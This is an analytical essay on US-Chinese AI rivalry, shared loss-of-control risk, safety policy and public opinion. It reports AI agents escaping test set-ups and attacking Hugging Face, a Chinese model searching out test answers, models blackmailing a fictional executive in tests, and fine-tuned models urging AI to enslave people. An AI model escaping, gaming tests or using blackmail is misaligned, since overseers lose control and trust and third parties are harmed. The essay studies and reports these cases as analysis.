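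The same change could make premise 2 less accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap suggests that Chinese developers would reach the current American level in early 2027. If they had weaker safeguards by then, they might have more incidents than American companies had in 2026. They might also have fewer, because they could read about those incidents and fix the same mistakes first. But Xu suggests that Chinese developers may have to speed up before they feel the risks, which would leave them less time for such fixes.

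Dangerous work may also be further along in China than it looks. According to Mint, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that Chinese researchers have made more progress on self-improving AI than many Westerners realize, partly because they use different terms for it. A recent DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behavior can be "untrustworthy." Chinese developers may therefore already be facing some of the problems that Xu thought were still ahead.

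### Would both programs fail for the same reasons?

If the two programs' failures have a common cause, one country's safety work may do little to lower the total danger. Both countries train large neural networks on huge amounts of text and then reward them for doing tasks well. The Hugging Face attack and Kimi K3's search for test answers also both seem to have been attempts to do well on a test by means the testers did not want.

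The 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment* gives stronger evidence because it reports an experiment that deliberately caused the same failure in American and Chinese models. The researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user about the security flaws. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful advice and said that AI should enslave people when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a set of selected questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder developed the same problem but showed it less often. The experiment found the same weakness in models from both countries, but it did not show that they would fail to the same degree.

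Models also make similar mistakes on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, another 2025 study, examined more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. This makes it less plausible that models fail completely independently, but choosing the same wrong answer on an exam doesn't show that they would escape at the same level of difficulty.

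Copying between developers could make models more alike. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from one of Anthropic's models. Business Standard reported that Moonshot had not responded. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 may have learned some of that model's tendencies along with its skills.

It is uncertain how much bad behavior would pass from one model to another this way. In the 2025 experiment *Subliminal Learning*, researchers made a model favor owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to favor owls, although the lists never mentioned them. But this worked only if both models had started from the same or a very similar base model. Claude and Kimi K3 probably started from different ones, so a fault that didn't show in Claude's answers might not pass to Kimi K3, but a fault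 that showed in their wording still could.

Copying can also make models less alike. Anthropic's filters block many requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would see few examples of that work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be one reason Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on cyberattacks. If so, copying gave the Chinese model some of the American model's abilities but not others. Copying might also transfer an ability without the original developer's filters and monitoring.

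The *AM-Bench* results also count against the idea that all models share the same faults, since no two of the ten models tested misbehaved in the same pattern. Most misbehaved most often when they had an opportunity and also faced a threat, but some smaller OpenAI models misbehaved at least as often with the opportunity alone. If broadly similar methods can produce one model that almost never misbehaves in these scenarios and another that misbehaves more than half the time, the details of training must matter a great deal.

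The main difference between the two national programs is probably how they release their models. Leading Chinese companies often release open models, while leading American companies mostly keep theirs private, though OpenAI and Meta have released some open ones. TC260's framework acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy.

This matters for loss of control because the developers of an open model can no longer stop it. If OpenAI discovers that a private model is dangerous, it can shut down the computers running it. Moonshot cannot do that with copies of Kimi K3 on other people's computers. Each owner can still switch off their own copy, which works if the model is too weak to resist, but relying on this would be a poor safeguard for superintelligence.

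Open release also has advantages for safety. Outsiders can study a model without the developer's permission, which is how Frontier Security could test Kimi K3. After the July attack, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze what OpenAI's agents had done, because more restricted American models were less useful for the job, according to Outlook India. Chinese companies might also stop publishing weights as their models become more dangerous or more valuable, so the first Chinese superintelligence might not be an open model.

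Some causes of failure are shared mainly by companies in the same country. Business Standard reports that the escapes at the three American companies involved faulty test set-ups by the same outside firm. One contractor's mistake can therefore affect several companies, even if each has tried to be careful. An American and a Chinese developer are less likely to share contractors, managers or government inspectors than two developers in the same country, so failures of this kind should coincide less often between them.

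The evidence therefore suggests that the programs' failures would be partly correlated. If the main difficulty is that rewarding good behavior cannot reliably give an AI good goals, both programs are likely to have it. But a careless test or releasing a model too early may cause just one program to fail. Even a shared flaw might not make both fail at once. If American AI reached the dangerous level first and its failure were survivable, China would have some months to learn from it.

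### What today's models can show about superintelligence

The tests and incidents show that developers in both countries have trained models that sometimes break rules to complete a task, which is good evidence against the view that only the other side's AI could misbehave. They also show that some models misbehave much less than others in the same situations, so what a developer does can make a difference, at least at present levels of ability.

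These test results do not measure the chance that either country would lose control of a superintelligence. A model that blackmails a fictional executive in 79 percent of runs does not have a 79 percent chance of escaping, because the researchers chose the situation and the model had no realistic way to survive outside the company's computers. A result near zero does not guarantee safety either, because models can often tell when they are being tested, though this does not prove that they are hiding anything.

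A more capable AI may also defeat safeguards that work today. In the 2026 incidents, people could eventually find the agents and shut them down. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, today's differences in safeguards will hardly matter once it exists. Someone who expects better testing and monitoring to keep improving control can reasonably give more weight to the differences between Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

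In the earlier example, slowing down made an accident more likely only if the rival's risk was above about 39 percent, almost twice ours. We can't tell from the current evidence whether China's risk of losing control of a superintelligence is half of America's, equal to it or twice as high. To justify racing on the ground that China is much more dangerous, Cruz would need to show that Chinese developers are likely to behave much worse than American ones when their systems are far more capable than Kimi K3.

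## What governments and the public take "shared risk" to mean

"Shared risk" can mean that a failure in either program would endanger both sides, that the same cause could make both programs fail, or that each side's obedient AI threatens the other. People who use the term differently can want opposite policies even when they agree about how likely each program is to fail. In late 2026, some American officials switched from one meaning to another within a single interview.

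### The policy each meaning supports

Shared exposure is a reason for common minimum standards. In the earlier example, our extra safety work reduced the total risk to 24 percent, and even a perfect program would leave it at 20 percent. A rule that limited every program to at most 10 percent risk would lower the total to 14.5 percent without requiring more work from us, since our own risk was already down to 5 percent. A government that believes in shared exposure should therefore be willing to give up a good deal to get its rival to accept even a mediocre standard.

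The belief that the risk is shared can also make a government more hostile. If a mistake in a Chinese laboratory could kill Americans, the United States has a stake in what that laboratory does. An official who doubts that China would keep to a safety standard then has a reason to cut off its supply of chips or sabotage its data centers.

A common cause of failure is a reason for joint research. Suppose both programs use a training method with a hidden flaw, which has a 15 percent chance of making both lose control of their AI. Each program also has a 6 percent chance of failing for some reason of its own. Each program's risk is then about 20 percent, as before, and the total danger that at least one fails is about 25 percent. If American researchers fix the flaw only in American AI, the total stays at 25 percent, because the Chinese program still fails whenever the flaw would have made both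 fail. If both countries use the fix, the total falls to about 12 percent.

With these numbers, a country that kept such a fix to itself would be no safer from accidents than if it had never found one. But that result also depends on each country being exposed to accidents from the other's AI. If each were harmed only by its own AI, the fix would cut America's danger from 20 to 6 percent whatever China did, and the main benefit of joint research would be to find the fix sooner or more cheaply.

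Someone who worries about mutual threat may want to keep a method for controlling AI secret. If the method lowers China's chance of losing control of its AI from 20 to 5 percent, it also raises China's chance of having an obedient AI from 80 to 95 percent. Whether an American should want that depends on what China would order the AI to do.

Mutual threat can lead to either arms control or an arms race. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses and long-range missile launchers, although each still saw the other as its main enemy. They could do this partly because each could count the other's launchers from satellites. Satellites can't show what an AI model is able to do, so a government that fears its rival's AI has more reason to try to stay ahead.

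### How "AI threatens us all" changes its meaning

Suppose a scientist tells a Senate committee that AI threatens us all, meaning that an AI that escaped would harm people everywhere. A senator might then reason like this:

1. AI threatens us all.
2. China is building AI.
3. So China threatens us.
4. So we must stay ahead of China.

Line 3 follows if it means that a Chinese laboratory might have an accident. Line 4 treats China as an enemy that would use its AI on purpose. The word "threatens" fits both a leaking reactor and an army, so the senator may not notice the change in meaning. Staying ahead may still be right, but the scientist's warning doesn't support it without another claim, for example that a controlled American AI could stop an escaped Chinese one.

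A Chinese official might read the same sentence and conclude that the warning is a way to hold China back. The people who say it most loudly run the leading American companies, and they want everyone to slow down. If everyone slowed down equally, the Americans would still be ahead. An engineer in either country might take "us all" to mean everyone who trains AI this way, and suggest that they work on the problem together.

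One way to find out what someone means by "shared risk" is to ask how they would feel if the rival's AI were certain to obey its owners. A person who fears an escape would be relieved, while a person who fears the rival government would be more worried. Asking whether it would matter if the rival trained its AI in a completely different way can help establish whether they have a common cause in mind.

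### Amodei's appeal and Beijing's reply

Dario Amodei's September essay combined two of these meanings. He wanted companies to slow down because AI might escape control, which is an appeal to shared exposure. He also wanted the United States and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible," as CBS News quoted him, so that they would have time to slow down safely. A person can consistently believe in both dangers, but as an offer to Beijing, the essay amounted to asking China to help with a common problem while staying behind in AI.

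On September 14, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called for AI's "open and inclusive development." ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presented the statement as a reply to Amodei's call to limit China's abilities. Guo's published remarks did not discuss whether AI might escape.

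That silence is weak evidence that Chinese leaders dismiss the danger, since a government can believe a warning but distrust the person giving it. CBS News reported that Xi Jinping had warned of a "loss of control" in June and called in July for countries to keep AI under human control. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told the network that Beijing saw the proposed slowdown as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance."

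President Trump was at that point concerned almost entirely with the competition. When reporters asked him on September 10 whether he worried that AI might lead to human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any" (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). He did worry that the United States would be in a very bad position if it didn't "win AI."

### The September talks

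That September the US and Chinese governments held the first round of a new dialogue on AI, a subject their officials had already discussed in Geneva in May 2024. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the round, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and preparations for the next one took place through the two countries' trade talks. This was convenient because the officials already knew each other, but it also meant that the same people were discussing a common danger and bargaining over tariffs.

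At their Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The channel makes sense whichever danger a government fears. OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If those agents had attacked a Chinese power grid instead, Beijing would have had a week to decide that the American government had done it. A call from Washington could have helped Chinese engineers stop the agents and could also have prevented retaliation. But a government that had attacked on purpose might make the same call.

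Trump ruled out closer cooperation. He told reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes." That position allows an incident channel, but joint research into a common flaw would be difficult if neither side could show the other its work.

The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence." Beijing said only that it "respects" Trump's use of the term and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Since Trump uses the term for all AI, a dialogue with that name could focus on chatbots and never cover the systems Amodei was worried about.

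### "Joint guardrails"

Trump's language changed during the autumn. At a rally in Arizona on October 14, he said that AI could become "too 'super'" and that people had to keep an eye on it, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. In Shenzhen in November, he still said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation," as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He met Xi there on November 19. The next day he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed "to do some joint guardrails, the two of us," according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

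Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. The agreement resembles a narrower one from November 2024, when the White House said that Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

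In the same interview, Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models and that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The claim about attacks is wrong, since OpenAI's agents carried out the best-known one of the year. The interview shows how easily a speaker can shift from describing a danger both countries face to describing a danger one poses to the other. Trump made much the same shift at his press conference, where he announced the guardrails and also said that "whoever wins SI wins."

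Bessent was right that the military agreement does not conflict with the race. A country can require an officer to approve every AI-assisted attack and still try to build the best AI. The rule might prevent an accidental war. It would do little about an escaped superintelligence, which would act without an officer's approval, and it would not protect either country from an attack that the other's officers approved.

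China's account of the meeting is shorter. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control. It does not mention guardrails, military decisions or anything Trump said about AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported, citing the Chinese readout, that both sides had pledged more cooperation on AI.

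The accounts are compatible if the presidents agreed on little more than the principle of human control. That principle is easy to accept because it doesn't specify which humans are in control. An AI weapon is under human control whether a Chinese or an American general commands it.

### The *Qiushi* article

Four days before Trump announced the guardrails, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much stronger warning. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article said that in an "intelligence explosion," AI might develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

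Readers disagree about how significant the article is. Some Chinese readers take the journal's term more loosely, as an "intelligence burst," which might mean only rapid progress. The article also did not call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's view rather than a change in government policy.

A government could accept the whole article and still refuse a slowdown, and instead reduce the danger at home while continuing to compete. Sheehan suggested to CBS News that both countries could do this, which he calls "AI safety in parallel." Each would work on safety because its own security required it, whatever the other did. In the worked example, if both countries did the extra safety work without any agreement, the total danger would fall from 36 percent to a little under 10 percent. They would not have to agree on what "shared risk" means, but each would have to believe that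 its own AI could get out of control.

UDN reported that the second round of the dialogue would take place on November 27.

### Who gains from the story of a race

Critics think that describing AI as a race between countries does harm by itself. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at the University of Cambridge, warned in 2018 that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety even if nobody was racing. In 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and coauthors argued that American companies had promoted the race narrative to serve their own interests.

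Plenty of evidence shows that companies have found competition with China a useful argument. In April 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes at a Senate hearing, which included a prepared answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted works and American ones could not. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI worked for the Pentagon, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America had to win the AI war. By November 2026 Wang was Meta's chief AI officer and was warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence, VOA reported.

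Companies can also gain from arguing the opposite. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, and in April 2026 Jensen Huang, then its head, complained that treating China as an adversary kept American and Chinese researchers from talking to each other.

There may still be a race. A company can exaggerate a real rivalry, and its competitors may believe the exaggeration. If Chinese leaders hear for years that America means to win at any cost, they have reason to start racing even if they had not planned to. Some Chinese companies now show signs of that ambition. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea." The same writer thinks Chinese companies are starting to take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

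### Who gains from talk of danger

The opposite suspicion is that people talk about a common danger to hold a competitor back. *AI for good*, published by People's Daily in June 2026, accused some American companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry with false narratives and blocking cooperation. Trump similarly suspected that warnings of AI danger from critics in his own country would help China. In September he said that only China was happy about the warnings, CBS News reported.

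Beijing has some reason to be suspicious. Amodei's plan for slowing down includes tighter controls on chips for China. On November 16, three days before the presidents met, the United States announced new limits on Chinese access to American chips through data centers abroad. Guo called American export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" the next day, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

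Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. In June 1946 the United States, the only country with the bomb, proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first and saw the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

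The Americans who wrote that plan were right that nuclear weapons endangered everyone, but the plan would also have kept their country ahead for years. Because a true warning can also benefit the people who give it, rivals may suspect their motives. A government can answer that suspicion by making a significant concession early. If Washington wanted Beijing to believe that a slowdown was about safety, it could accept inspections of its own data centers first, or agree to limits that would slow the leader as much as the follower.

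### What surveys have found

An old experiment tested these messages directly. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned 2,000 American adults to four groups, as they report in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). One group read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. A second read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and the fourth read no message.

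All of them then said how much they agreed with two policies: investing more in military AI even if this made an arms race worse, and working hard to cooperate with China even if America had to give up some of its advantages.

The warning about war lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent. Otherwise, the messages, including the nationalist one and the appeal to common humanity, had little effect. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Many Americans therefore saw no conflict between building up military AI and cooperating with China, and politicians who promise both may be giving voters what they want.

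The experiment provides little evidence about shared exposure. The message that worked was about a war between two countries, which is a form of mutual threat, and nobody in the study read a warning that AI might escape. The experiment also took place more than four years before ChatGPT came out, when most people had given these questions little thought.

In more recent polls, Americans prefer caution, but the wording often mixes different dangers. In a 2024 YouGov poll of 1,040 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. In the question, the careful approach meant keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone who feared China could choose it without wanting to cooperate with China.

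In a spring 2025 Gallup poll of about 3,100 American adults, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred faster development. The question did not mention China, so the result does not show how many people would accept a slowdown if they thought China would take the lead.

Hostility toward the other country may matter more than how a speaker describes AI. In 2024, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek published matching survey experiments from China and the United States. In both countries they found evidence of thinking that leads to arms races, in which people fail to see that the other side may be acting out of fear. Asking people to consider the other side's point of view helped less than scholars had expected, and it could backfire when people felt that the other country threatened their identity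 or goals. The experiments were not about AI, but they give reason to doubt that telling two suspicious publics about a common danger would be enough to make them cooperate.

### Countries with no frontier program

Most countries, such as Kenya and New Zealand, are not building anything close to a superintelligence. The original argument's conclusion holds for them, because making their own AI safe cannot protect them from someone else's. In the worked example, they face a 36 percent danger if neither power does the extra safety work, and 24 percent if one power does, whichever one it is.

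Such a country may also care less about who wins. In the example where a controlled AI gives perfect protection, slowing down cut America's chance of winning with a controlled AI from 72 to 47.5 percent, so an American who feared a Chinese victory had a reason to race. But slowing down also raised the chance that someone would control the first superintelligence from 80 to 87.5 percent. A country that expected about the same treatment from either winner would therefore want America to slow down. An American ally that feared China, such as Japan, might still prefer a race.

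A country that expected bad treatment from both powers would have more reason to want a halt. Suppose it thinks life under either power's superintelligence would be half as good as life in a world where nobody builds one. If a halt is worth 1 to it, a race is worth 0.40 and the slowdown about 0.44. Poor countries might value a halt less, because they may have the most to gain from AI that can do the work of doctors and engineers they don't have.

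China has been appealing to developing countries' hope of catching up in AI, and the shared risk they hear about from Beijing is often the risk of missing out. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI development should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, according to Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026). A new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, is meant to help developing countries catch up. Chinese companies also give away strong open models.

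Washington has lately treated several countries as a way for chips to reach China. A November rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump also said in November that he would not let American companies build data centers abroad, KJZZ reported. A government in one of these countries could reasonably feel that the United States and China both talk about dangers to all humanity and then ask it to choose a side.

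A country's own safety rules can still do some good at home. It can require data centers to be able to shut down quickly, and it can protect its power grid and hospitals. These measures would make it harder for an escaped AI to hide there, but they would not lower the chance of an escape abroad, in California or Beijing.

A few countries have more influence. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so America's and China's long-term plans both depend on what the Dutch government allows it to sell. Under American pressure, that government has kept the best of those machines out of China since 2019. Restricting sales to America would be harder, because ASML makes an essential part of the machines in San Diego. The European Union can set conditions for models that companies sell in Europe, but a developer could keep its most dangerous model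 in its own laboratory instead of selling it.

Small countries have sometimes changed a stronger country's behavior. In 1973 New Zealand and Australia took France to the International Court of Justice over nuclear tests in the South Pacific that had spread fallout to both countries. The court told France to avoid causing more fallout there while it considered the case. France rejected the court's authority and kept testing. New Zealand sent a frigate to the area with a cabinet minister on board. In 1974 France announced that it would move its tests underground. The underground tests continued until 1996, with a pause in the early 1990s.

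New Zealand and Australia ended the fallout from French nuclear tests without ending France's weapons program. France could make that concession because testing underground kept most of the harm away from other countries. An AI developer has no equally simple way to keep a superintelligence's failure inside its own borders, so countries making a similar protest would have to ask the developer to stop building it, which is a much larger demand.

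In 1976, after dropping its own plans for nuclear weapons, Sweden proposed that scientists from many countries, including both superpowers, work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Their group worked for two decades, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests drew on its methods. Methods for checking how a country uses its AI chips are still at an early stage. A country with no frontier AI program could help develop them, and Washington and Beijing might each trust that country's equipment more than the other's.
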